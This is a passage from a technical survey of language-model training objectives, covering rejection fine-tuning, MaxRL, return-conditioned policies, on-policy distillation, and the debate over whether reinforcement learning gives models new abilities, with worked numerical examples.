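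If the agent can restart from the middle of a run, it can generate its own step-by-step feedback. If 3 of 10 continuations succeed from one point in an answer and 7 of 10 succeed after the next step, that step's estimated advantage is the difference, 0.4. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any policy can serve as step rewards without changing which policy is best. This follows from the performance difference lemma, because the advantages along a run add up, on average, to the return of the policy being trained minus a constant.

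Using $Q$, the expected success rate after each action, as feedback can favour the wrong policy. Suppose the first action leads to room A or room B. Room A always gives a reward of 0.6. Room B has a good action that earns 1 and a bad one that earns 0, and the policy that generates the feedback picks the good one only 10% of the time. That policy chooses each room half the time, so its expected return is 0.35.

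| Route | True return | Sum of $Q$ | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |
| Room B, good action | 1 | 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 | −0.25 + 0.9 = 0.65 |

The sum of $Q$ counts the expected success in room A twice and so ranks room A first. The advantages count only the change at each step and rank the routes correctly, but estimating them takes many extra samples. With 16 continuations from each of 20 steps, a single answer requires 320 more partial answers.

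### Surrogate losses inside reinforcement learning

RL removes the gap between log-loss and expected return in principle, but in practice it optimises surrogates of its own. One is PPO's clipped objective, which can keep rising after the true return has started to fall, so the trainer has to collect new samples regularly. Another is the squared prediction error that trainers usually minimise to fit the value function, even though the function's purpose is to improve decisions.

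The choice of this loss matters most in *value-based* methods, which have no separate policy. They predict the return of each action and take the action with the highest prediction, much like the forecasters in decision-focused learning. Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues show in *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the return such a method loses is at most the sum of two average absolute errors, one for the best actions and one for the actions it chooses. Squared error gives a looser bound.

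Minimising absolute error directly would not work, because it leads to predictions of the median return instead of the mean. If an action pays 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, its median return is 0, so the agent would prefer an action that always pays 0.1. Log-loss avoids this. For a return $y$ between 0 and 1 and a prediction $x$, it is

$$y\ln\frac1x+(1-y)\ln\frac1{1-x}$$

and its average is lowest when $x$ is the mean return. If the return is simply pass or fail, this is the ordinary log-loss of a classifier that predicts success.

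Ayoub and colleagues show that log-loss has an advantage over squared error when the best policy achieves nearly the maximum return. With log-loss, the shortfall in return then shrinks like $1/n$ as the number of samples $n$ grows, whereas squared error can leave prediction errors that shrink only like $1/\sqrt n$. In their example, a common situation has a return of almost exactly 1, and a rare one, which occurs with probability $1/n$, has a return of 1 or 0 with equal probability. The learner chooses between the true prediction and one that is slightly too low in the common situation and 0 in the rare one.

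With $n=100$, the second prediction is too low by 0.033 in the common situation. At least 18% of the time, the data contain exactly one rare case, with a return of 0. The total squared error is then 0.25 for the true prediction and 0.11 for the second, so the learner wrongly chooses the second. Under log-loss, the second prediction's loss is 0.69 lower on the rare case but about 2.3 higher over the 99 common ones, so the learner chooses correctly. Returns that are always close to 1 vary little by chance, so a consistent error of 0.033 is strong evidence against a prediction. Log-loss accounts for this, while squared error treats a gap of 0.033 the same everywhere.

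The experiment compared the losses on balancing a pendulum upright, using data from a random policy that usually let it fall within about six steps. With a simple set of input features, policies trained with log-loss failed less often than those trained with squared error. With a richer set, the two did about equally well in the end, though learning was faster with log-loss. This suggests that the choice of surrogate can matter even when the reward is exactly what the trainer wants, but one small task with linear models does not establish that log-loss is generally better for value functions.

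## Training objectives between likelihood and expected reward

Supervised fine-tuning and RL differ in where the training answers come from and how much weight each answer gets. Other combinations of source and weighting give algorithms between the two, and some avoid RL's slow start without needing a demonstrator.

### Imitating one's own successes

The simplest of these algorithms is *rejection fine-tuning*, which needs only questions and a verifier:

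1. The model writes several answers to each question.
2. The trainer keeps the answers that the verifier accepts.
3. The trainer fine-tunes the model on them with ordinary log-loss.
4. The trainer may repeat the process with the new model.

STaR (2022) and ReST-EM, two well-known versions for mathematics and code, restart training from the original pretrained model in each round, so each round affects the next only through the answers it keeps.

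This procedure never computes a policy gradient, but it does push up a lower bound on expected reward. The proof in Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, takes a few lines. Let $\pi_0$ be the policy that wrote the answers, and let the reward $R$ never be negative. Since $u\ge 1+\ln u$ for every positive $u$,

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_0(y)}R(y)\right]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\left[R(y)\left(1+\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[R(y)\ln\pi_\theta(y)\big]+\text{constant}$$

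If $\pi_\theta$ also produces successful answers that $\pi_0$ never does, $J$ is higher still. When $R$ is 0 or 1, the last average is the log-likelihood of the successful answers multiplied by the success rate of $\pi_0$. When $R$ takes other values, each answer is weighted by its reward, which gives an older method called *reward-weighted regression*.

The bound is exact when $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_0$ and loosens as the model improves. If fine-tuning multiplies the probability of every successful answer by the same factor, raising the success rate from $p_0$ to $p$, the bound is $p_0(1+\ln(p/p_0))$. When the success rate rises from 50% to 100%, the bound is 0.85, fairly close to the true value of 1. When it rises from 1% to 100%, the bound is only 0.056.

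The bound also falls without limit if the model stops giving one of the successful answers, even if it gives another correct answer. Qin and Springenberg reduce this problem by giving more weight to the successes that the current model is more likely to produce. This tightens the bound but makes the gradient noisier, so they limit how extreme the weights can be. Their method did better than ordinary fine-tuning on the same data and scored 66.7% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition.

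Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, worked out what a perfect fit to the successes would achieve. By Bayes' rule, the new policy is

$$\pi_+(a\mid s)=\pi_0(a\mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the old policy's chance of success after action $a$, and $V(s)$ is its average chance of success in that state. Actions that succeed more often than average become more likely. Russo proves that this never lowers the success rate, and that the relative advantage gained in each state is the squared standard deviation of $Q$ across the policy's actions, divided by $V^2$.

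The gain can therefore be tiny. In Russo's example, one slot machine pays out 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%, and the old policy plays each half the time. Imitating the successes raises the chance of playing the better machine to 50.5%, which raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, or 1% of the possible improvement. Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that repeating the process converges to the best policy that uses only actions the original policy sometimes takes. But each round here multiplies the odds of playing the better machine by only 505/495, so it takes about 230 rounds to play it 99% of the time.

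Mathematics problems are at the other extreme. If the verifier's result depends only on the text, each answer either always passes or always fails, and a model that fit the successes perfectly would go from a 1% success rate to 100% in one round. In practice, the model has few successes to learn from, with none on some questions, and has to generalise to questions it has not seen.

Russo also shows how close rejection fine-tuning is to REINFORCE. Just after the model writes its answers, the gradient of log-likelihood on the successful ones is $\nabla\rho/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the success rate, and it points in the same direction as the policy gradient. If the trainer collects new answers after every step, the two methods are the same apart from the step size. If the trainer takes many steps on the same answers, the model instead moves towards a fixed target, $\pi_+$. This requires fewer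 samples, but the model learns only from the successes already collected.

### How self-imitation can run down

Training only on verified successes does not guarantee that a model keeps succeeding. In *Success Can Still Fail*, Ng and Dodgson (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter coding model clean up files over up to ten rounds. An attempt succeeded if it deleted at least 5% of the disposable files, kept the protected ones and left the system usable. In each round, they trained a new set of adjustable weights on top of the same pretrained model, using successes from up to three recent rounds and 500 fixed examples.

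Ng and Dodgson compared ordinary SFT with a variant called dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which multiplies each token's log-loss by the model's current probability of that token. Because $p\,\nabla\ln p=\nabla p$, DFT follows the gradient of the probability itself. It is therefore the exact policy gradient for predicting each recorded token, with the weight $p(1-p)$ that made classifiers learn slowly. They also tried adding a penalty on KL divergence from the pretrained model to each method. All four versions started from the same successes:

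| Training objective | Mean success after round 6 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.2% | Every run stopped by round 8, with too few successes to continue |
| SFT with the penalty | 3.0% | Every run stopped by round 8 |
| DFT | 22.2% | Two of three runs reached round 10 |
| DFT with the penalty | 61.5% | All runs reached round 10, with 92.3% success |

The successes DFT had collected were still useful. When Ng and Dodgson trained the pretrained model on them again, this time with DFT and the penalty, it reached 66.8% instead of 22.2%. This may be because a successful run can contain incidental or mistaken actions, and log-loss pushes hardest on the actions the model gives the lowest probability. The experiment covers only one task and one model, with three starting datasets, so it does not show that SFT on successes usually collapses.

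Training a model on its own samples can make its answers less varied by chance. Suppose a model gives two correct answers with equal probability. In each round, it samples one answer, and training raises that answer's probability by five percentage points. The average change is zero, but either change leaves the model less evenly split. After many rounds, it may give one answer nearly all the time. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) prove that this noise lowers entropy on average, under a condition on the shape of the updates. The same happens even when the trainer penalises every sampled answer instead of rewarding it. They argue that this effect contributes to the loss of variety in RL, which also trains a model repeatedly on its own samples.

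### Early ways to put a reward into the likelihood

Machine translation researchers faced the gap between log-loss and outcomes well before large language models. A recorded translation is only one of many good ones, and evaluators score the whole sentence. Och optimised the evaluation metric directly in 2003, and Shen and others did the same for neural networks in 2016, as Dhanakshirur and colleagues recount.

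Shen's method, *minimum risk training*, samples a shortlist of translations from the model, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, and lowers the average error over the list, weighted by those probabilities. It needs reference translations to measure the error. Apart from the shortlist, the objective is expected reward, so, as in RL, the model doesn't improve if every candidate is equally bad.

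*Reward-augmented maximum likelihood*, which Norouzi and others proposed in 2016, keeps log-loss but changes the examples. It replaces the single reference answer with a distribution over answers,

$$q(y)\propto e^{r(y)/\tau}$$

where $r(y)$ scores how close an answer is to the reference. The trainer samples answers from $q$ and fits the model to them as if a demonstrator had written them. Suppose there are three candidates that score 1, 0.8 and 0. With $\tau=0.5$, they make up about 55%, 37% and 7% of the examples. With $\tau=0.1$, the shares are 88%, 12% and almost nothing, and as $\tau$ approaches zero the method becomes ordinary log-loss on the reference.

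This is the loss that Chen, Gummadi and colleagues used for classifiers, without their squared-error term. Unlike expected reward, it lets the trainer prepare all the examples in advance, without sampling from the model. However, it requires a way to sample from $q$. This is feasible when small edits to a reference answer usually produce other good answers, but a small edit to a proof usually makes it wrong. Even a model that fits $q$ perfectly puts some probability on inferior answers unless $\tau$ is close to zero.

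### Maximising the likelihood of success

In rejection fine-tuning, the way the trainer combines successful attempts determines how much weight harder questions get. Suppose a model tries two questions 100 times each and solves one 50 times and the other once. If the trainer pools all the successes, the easier question supplies 50 times as many examples. If the trainer first averages the gradients within each question, the two questions count equally. At the start of a round, pooling on average follows the gradient of expected reward. Averaging within each question comes close to the gradient of the *log* of the success rate, given enough attempts.

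*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, published in February 2026, turns the second choice into an RL algorithm, MaxRL. Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a question correctly, counting every acceptable way of writing the answer. Standard RL maximises the average of $p$ over questions, while MaxRL aims to maximise the average of $\ln p$. MaxRL therefore uses the likelihood of success rather than the likelihood of a particular text, which SFT uses.

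The two objectives are connected by a standard series:

$$\ln p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

Since $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that $k$ attempts all fail, it equals one minus pass@k. Taking gradients gives

$$\nabla\ln p=\nabla\,\text{pass@}1+\tfrac12\nabla\,\text{pass@}2+\tfrac13\nabla\,\text{pass@}3+\dots$$

The first term is the gradient of expected reward, so standard RL is a first-order approximation to maximum likelihood. The approximation is poor when $p$ is small, because the chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts matters most in that case. Keeping the first $T$ terms gives a range of objectives, from standard RL at $T=1$ to maximum likelihood as $T \to \infty$.

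Each objective in this range multiplies $\nabla p$ by a weight that depends on the success rate. The weight is 1 for expected reward, $1/p$ for likelihood and $(1-(1-p)^T)/p$ for MaxRL. GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, has a weight of $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ when groups are large:

| Success rate | Expected reward | GRPO | MaxRL, $T=16$ | MaxRL, $T=128$ | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
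| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 72.4 | 100 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 99% | 1 | 10.1 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

When a model solves a question 1% of the time, likelihood weights that question 100 times as heavily as expected reward does. The gradient of expected reward with respect to the log-odds of success is 0.0099 for this question and 0.25 for one that the model solves half the time, so the easier question's gradient is 25 times as large. Under likelihood, the gradients are 0.99 and 0.5, so the harder question's is twice as large. GRPO's weighting lies between the two for hard questions, but GRPO also gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always solves.

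The MaxRL algorithm is a small change to REINFORCE. The model writes $N$ answers to a question, of which $K$ are correct. REINFORCE adds up $\nabla\ln\pi_\theta$ over the correct answers and divides by $N$, while MaxRL divides by $K$. If one answer in 16 is correct, it gets a weight of 1 instead of 1/16. If none is correct, there is no update.

A short argument shows what dividing by $K$ achieves. The average of $\nabla\ln\pi_\theta$ over the model's correct answers is $\nabla p/p$, or $\nabla\ln p$. Whenever there is at least one success, the MaxRL estimate has this average. The chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^N$, so the overall average is

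$$\big(1-(1-p)^N\big)\,\nabla\ln p=\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}\,\nabla p$$

This is the MaxRL gradient with $T=N$. Drawing more samples reduces the noise in the gradient estimate, as in REINFORCE, but it also brings the objective closer to likelihood, whereas REINFORCE's objective stays the same.

MaxRL computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by that average. If one of 16 answers is correct, its advantage is 15 and each wrong answer's is −1, compared with 3.87 and −0.26 in GRPO.

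### How well MaxRL works

On ImageNet, REINFORCE made almost no progress, but MaxRL closely followed ordinary log-loss training once it had enough samples per image. REINFORCE and MaxRL were trained on the same successes, which is good evidence that the way REINFORCE weighted them caused much of its trouble.

The next test used a million computer-generated mazes and a small network that had already learned a little from solved examples. It compared MaxRL with GRPO and with RLOO, a version of REINFORCE that uses the other attempts at the same maze as a baseline. MaxRL did better with 4 training attempts per maze than RLOO did with 128, and better with 16 than GRPO did with 128. Both results held for every number of attempts allowed at test time.

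MaxRL's advantage took longer to appear when data were scarce. A 360-million-parameter model made up to 50 training passes over the same school mathematics problems. RLOO and GRPO reached their best single-answer accuracy after about 10 passes, and MaxRL overtook them only after about 30. But training with RLOO or GRPO removed much of the original model's ability to find a correct answer when allowed many attempts, while training with MaxRL mostly improved it.

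The largest experiment trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 attempts per problem. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO. It also improved pass@k over both GRPO and the original model in seven of eight comparisons. It needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples to reach the same pass@k as GRPO. That reduction applies only if a perfect verifier can pick out the correct answer when people use the model.

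Sixteen attempts are still too few to give very hard questions their full weight. A question with a 1% success rate needs about 230 attempts to reach 90% of its likelihood weight. *SERA* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) therefore moves attempts from easy questions to hard ones while keeping the total fixed. This improved on MaxRL in mazes and mathematics when the models could make several attempts at test time.

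More weight on hard questions is not always better. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) considers weights of the form $p^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma=0$ gives expected reward, $\gamma=1$ gives likelihood, and higher values favour hard questions further. Its analysis suggests that the best $\gamma$ depends on how the trainer measures success, how easily training improves performance on each question, and how noisy the estimates are. Expected reward by definition gives the best direction for improving average success in a single small step. The case for likelihood depends on what happens in later steps, as in Osband's analysis of classifiers.

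MaxRL's heavy weight on rare successes is also a problem when the verifier makes mistakes. If the verifier accepts only one of 16 answers, and that answer is wrong, it still gets the full weight of a real success. The method as published requires a reward of either 0 or 1, so it does not directly cover tasks with partial credit.

### Asking for a high return

Rejection fine-tuning discards failed runs, whereas a *return-conditioned policy* learns from all runs by taking the return as part of its input. The trainer takes recorded runs of any quality and fits a network to predict each action from the state and the return that followed. When the user then enters a high return, the network chooses actions that would typically precede it. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer (2021), which uses the same kind of network as a language model. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning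 For Economics* (2026), a much smaller network trained in the same way matched it on most of a standard set of simulated movement tasks, so the benefit seems to come from including the return in the input rather than from using a transformer.

With unlimited data, the network learns how often each action appeared in recorded runs that ended with a given return. In a random environment, a high return may reflect luck more than a good choice. Suppose the recordings come from a policy that plays two slot machines equally often. The safe machine always pays 0.6. The risky one pays 1 with probability 30% and nothing otherwise, so its average payout is 0.3. Every recorded return of 1 came from the risky machine, so a network asked for a return of 1 always plays it:

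| Policy | Chance of playing the safe machine | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the recordings | 50% | 0.45 |
| Ask for a return of 1 | 0% | 0.30 |
| Ask for a return of 0.6 | 100% | 0.60 |
| Imitate each run in proportion to its return | 67% | 0.50 |

Asking for a return of 0.6 works, but choosing that number requires already knowing what the best policy earns. More recordings do not help, because the network already predicts the past correctly. Asking for a higher return than any in the recordings is also unreliable, because the network was never trained on such requests.

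Reward-weighted regression, in the last row of the table, improves on the recordings because it counts the risky machine's losses as well as its wins. Russo shows that the same guarantee against getting worse then applies, even in a random environment. Training can make performance worse when success is defined as passing a high threshold but the goal is a high average.

A moderate threshold can still be better than no threshold. Russo simulates 100 machines: 99 have payouts that average 0.5 but vary widely, and one reliably pays about 0.9. Moderate-to-high thresholds favour the reliable machine more strongly than weighting by return does. Very high thresholds favour the volatile machines and make the policy worse than the one that produced the recordings. Text generation without outside tools avoids this problem because the environment adds no randomness once the model has chosen its tokens.

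### A teacher that grades every token

On-policy distillation, in which a teacher model supplies next-token probabilities for answers that the student writes, combines the dense feedback of imitation with RL's practice of training on the learner's own attempts. The method needs prompts and access to the teacher's probabilities, but no reward or recorded answers. Its objective is to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

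where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $s_t$ is the prompt plus the student's text so far. Comparing the full distributions takes a lot of memory, so most implementations look only at the token that the student chose. They use $\ln\pi_T-\ln\pi_\theta$ for that token as its advantage in an ordinary policy gradient update. A token that the teacher finds twice as likely as the student does gets an advantage of 0.69.

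On-policy distillation dates back at least to ImitKD in 2020, and developers adopted it widely in 2025 and 2026. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models that used it. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reports matching the results of RL on reasoning benchmarks with far less computation, roughly a tenth according to McKay's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*. The saving is plausible because every token receives feedback, but the comparison assumes that a suitable teacher has already been trained.

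Distillation can also transfer a habit rather than an ability. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (July 2026) described shortening a 35-billion-parameter model's reasoning by distilling from a teacher that reasoned more briefly. The student maintained its performance, although the training included no reward for correct answers.

A student that fits its teacher perfectly also reproduces the teacher's mistakes, but a stronger teacher does not always produce a stronger student. Li and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved through RL and distilled it from its own pre-RL version. It lost almost all of its gains. They then used a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family that scored slightly higher than the student, and the student fell to about the same level as with the first teacher. The two teachers' predictions on the student's text were apparently so similar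 that the larger teacher's extra ability made no difference.

Distillation worked much better when the teacher had learned something new through RL. It also helped if the teacher and student already favoured similar tokens. In successful runs, the overlap between their most likely tokens rose from 72% to 91%, while in failed runs it hardly changed. Li and colleagues fixed some failing runs by first training the student with SFT on the teacher's answers.

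Huang and colleagues attribute part of this pattern to noise in the updates. When the student matches the teacher exactly, every token's advantage is zero, so on-policy distillation makes no update. SFT on the teacher's answers still makes random updates, because each batch contains only some of the possible answers. When the two models are far apart, on-policy distillation can be the noisier method. If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it one in a million, the advantage is about −13, and a few such tokens can dominate a batch. This supports using SFT first and on-policy distillation once the student is close to the teacher.

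The sampled version of the loss also discards useful information. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) notes that a token gets the same advantage whether the student and teacher give it probabilities of 0.08 and 0.8 or 0.0001 and 0.001, even though the teacher strongly favors the token in the first case and both models give it a very low probability in the second. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (Cao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) identifies a different problem with tokens about which the student is confident. If the student gives a token 99% and the teacher gives it 50%, the advantage is −0.68, but the softmax multiplies the gradient on that token's log-odds by $1-0.99$, leaving −0.007. Most of the correction therefore happens only when the student samples a different token, which is rare. Cao and colleagues instead match the two probabilities directly, which restores a stronger signal on such tokens.

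Training on long answers is even harder. Li and colleagues found that the teacher's token-by-token feedback became less reliable later in a response, and that instability began in the later tokens and spread to earlier ones. Even teachers that failed to improve the student generally gave higher total scores to correct answers than to wrong ones, so these total scores contained useful information that the token-level updates did not use.

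## Outcome training in language models: ability, generalisation and forgetting

RL reinforces answers that a language model already sometimes produces. Researchers therefore disagree about whether it can give a model new abilities or only make existing ones more reliable. They have also compared how well RL and SFT generalise to new versions of a task, and how much each causes a model to forget its earlier abilities.

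### Giving the original model more attempts

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines the disputed terms. RL expands a model's capability if the trained model can solve a problem that the original could not solve with any number of attempts. It improves efficiency if both can solve the problem but the trained model succeeds more often. Under the literal definition, expansion is almost impossible because a softmax gives every possible text some probability. In practice, researchers give the original model a large but feasible number of attempts and count a problem as beyond its capability if all of them fail.

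Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this comparison on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained models did better. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the original models overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. Over one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

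An example with two questions shows how this can happen. Suppose a model solves one question 30% of the time and the other 2% of the time, and that RL raises the first rate to 95% but lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 47.5%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. With eight attempts per question, the model fails every attempt at the harder question 85% of the time, so RL has little chance to reinforce correct solutions to it. Updates from the easier question also change parameters that the model uses for both. Standard RL maximises only pass@1, so its objective does not count the fall in pass@256. MaxRL mostly avoided this kind of loss.

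A model can reach the right number through wrong reasoning, so some of the original models' successes might have been lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school mathematics questions that the original model had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. The same pattern appeared in programming, where it is very hard to pass every test by guessing. On two competition problems, the original model assigned the RL-trained model's answers about the same probability as its own more likely answers.

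By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by distillation on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, solved considerably more problems than the original model, however many attempts each was allowed. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning contained solutions that the smaller model would hardly ever have produced on its own.

These experiments used fairly small models and modest amounts of RL by later standards, and Yue and colleagues left open whether more RL would change the result. The results do not establish a limit on what current models can learn from rewards.

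### Evidence that RL can go further

Those who argue that RL gives models new abilities often point to trained models that outperform the original over several attempts as well as in one. *KARL* (2026) describes a search agent that, after three rounds of RL, did better with its best of two attempts than the original model did with its best of 16. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that applying RL directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics, whereas RL after SFT mainly made existing solutions more frequent. But 16 or 32 attempts are too few to show whether the original model could already find a solution. A model that succeeds 3% of the time has only a 39% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, while one that succeeds 60% of the time has an 84% chance in two, so RL could produce that difference just by making a rare solution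 common.

A more direct reply is to train for longer. ProRL, a 2025 study, argued that prolonged RL can enable a model to solve problems that the original model fails even with extensive sampling. This claim is hard to verify for an ordinary language model, because nobody knows everything its pretraining data contained. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), who cite ProRL in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, therefore built a small world in which they controlled all the data.

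In their task, a model reduces a string of letters to a single letter by applying replacement rules. They pretrained a network on single applications of the rules, then used GRPO with a reward for reaching the right final letter. The model could write only 256 tokens, just enough for the shortest single-step solution at difficulty level 1, and each further level needed one more step. Of the 16 test problems at each level, the pretrained model solved 10 at level 1, three at level 2, one at level 3 and none at levels 4 and 5 when given 1,024 attempts. After RL, the model could reliably solve problems at the hardest levels within 16 attempts, although its training had included only levels 1 to 3.

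It did this by merging steps. If "ae" reduces to "c" and "bc" reduces to "a", then "bae" reduces to "a", and the trained model learned to write this as one step. During the first several thousand updates, RL mainly made the single steps more reliable. Valid merged steps then became more common and eventually outnumbered single ones. In a similar test, the language model Qwen3-4B had to simplify logic circuits. After RL, it produced valid shortened solutions within 16 attempts that the original model rarely found in 1,024.

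Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at the start and then levelled off, because it also learned many invalid shortcuts. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid step appears in one of the 4 successes and 6 of the 12 failures. Rejection fine-tuning copies the success containing that step and ignores the failures. GRPO lowers the step's probability, because the step appears in a larger share of failures (50%) than of successes (25%). Russo's analysis implies that the two methods' updates have the same average direction when the samples are fresh, so the difference probably comes from small groups of attempts and repeated training on the same answers.

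This is good evidence that RL can build procedures that the original model almost never used. However, the new procedures combined steps the model already knew, and the short token limit strongly rewarded combining them. Whether the procedures appeared at all also depended on how pretraining had arranged the individual steps.

RL may need outside help when the original model lacks a necessary step. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured how many attempts a model needed to solve each problem, up to 256. They chose 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve, fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions, and then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They did this three times, measuring the limit again each time. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage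 points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. Although the teacher supplied very few solutions, their use means the gain cannot be credited to the reward alone.

### Finishing, reliability and reach

Token limits complicate all these comparisons. A model that is still reasoning when it reaches the limit scores zero, even if it was about to find the answer. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, separates this effect from changes in accuracy on finished answers. Suppose the original model finishes 60% of its answers and gets half of those right, scoring 30%. After RL it finishes 90% and gets 60% of those right, scoring 54%. Yang would attribute 18 points of the gain to finishing (the extra 30% of answers times the new 60% accuracy) and 6 points to reliability (the original 60% of answers times the ten-point rise in accuracy).

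A third part, *reach*, covers problems where the original model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong. Yang takes the RL model's score on these problems and subtracts the original model's score on problems the RL model always gets wrong. The subtraction matters because either model can, by bad luck, fail all eight attempts at a problem it sometimes solves.

Yang applied this to 20 released RL models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, all trained from models that already reasoned at length before answering. With a limit of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in score. On the physics problems where, at 4,000 tokens, the RL model finished more often and scored higher, it was right 68% of the time and the original model 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the original model was right 80% of the time on the same problems.

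Sixteen of the models had trained with limits that their originals rarely hit. On physics, the reliability of these sixteen rose by an average of 3.2 points, and finishing contributed only 0.2 points. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. For 144 physics problems that only an RL model had solved, Yang also sampled again or read the solutions, and confirmed only 3.5% of the successes.

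These results weaken the argument from longer training in at least one case. ProRL v2 is a later model in the ProRL series, and at the 8,000-token limit used in its training, its whole physics gain came from finishing more solutions. It did become somewhat more reliable on problems that both it and the model it was compared with nearly always finished. Finishing within a limit is still useful, since users also have limited time and money. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment, the merged steps helped partly by shortening solutions, but they were also new procedures. The pretrained model failed six of the 16 problems whose solutions fit in the available space, so lack of space was only part of its difficulty.

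The disagreement is therefore partly about what to count. Most of the measured gains in released open models came from finishing answers or answering more reliably, while the controlled experiments show that RL can sometimes extend a model's abilities much further when useful combinations of known steps are available. All the models Yang tested had already learned from stronger models' reasoning or similar data, which may have left less for RL to add.

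### Which pretrained models give RL a good start

If RL depends on successes that the model can already sample, a good starting model should give every good answer at least a modest probability. Pretraining log-loss measures this poorly because it is an average. Suppose two models answer questions that each have one right answer. Model A gives the right answer a 10% probability on every question. Model B gives it 99% on four out of five questions and 0.01% on the rest.

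| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | 2.30 | 1.85 |
| Pass@1 | 10% | 79% |
| Pass@64 | 99.9% | 80% |
| Questions with a right-answer probability below 1/64 | 0% | 20% |

Model B has the lower log-loss and is far better with one attempt. But A is the better candidate for RL, because it will produce a success to reinforce on almost every question. B succeeds on a hard question about once in 10,000 attempts, so RL can improve its score on hard questions only if what it learns from other questions carries over.

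Fan Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose a measure that corresponds to the last row of the table. Let $\pi_D$ be the distribution that the training data came from and $\hat\pi$ the model. The *coverage profile* is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N=\mathbb{P}_{x,\ y\sim\pi_D}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

which is the share of answers from the data distribution that the model makes at least $N$ times too rare. Despite its name, a lower value is better. Fan Chen and colleagues prove that a low value is necessary and sufficient for success when the model makes about $N$ attempts and a verifier picks the best. This assumes that the data themselves contain good answers reasonably often. If only 10% of them are good, the model needs roughly ten times as many attempts.

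Log-loss limits the coverage profile, but the limit is too loose to be useful for long answers. If $K$ is the KL divergence of the model from the data distribution, summed over all the tokens of an answer, then $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is at most $K/(\ln N-1)$. In the earlier example of a 1,000-token answer, $K$ was 10, so the bound would require about $10^{44}$ attempts to guarantee that the model misses no more than 10% of such answers.

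Fortunately, coverage can be good even when total log-loss is bad. Suppose a certain answer appears once in a million examples and the training set of 100,000 happens not to contain it. A model that simply copies the observed frequencies gives this answer zero probability, which makes its expected log-loss infinite. Yet it has missed only one answer in a million. A model that makes *many* recorded answers $N$ times too rare, by contrast, loses $\ln N$ in log-likelihood on each of them, so training would favour another model. Fan Chen and colleagues turn this reasoning into a bound of the form

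$$\mathrm{Cov}_N\lesssim\frac{1}{\ln N}\cdot\frac{\text{fine complexity}}{n}+\frac{\text{coarse complexity}}{n}$$

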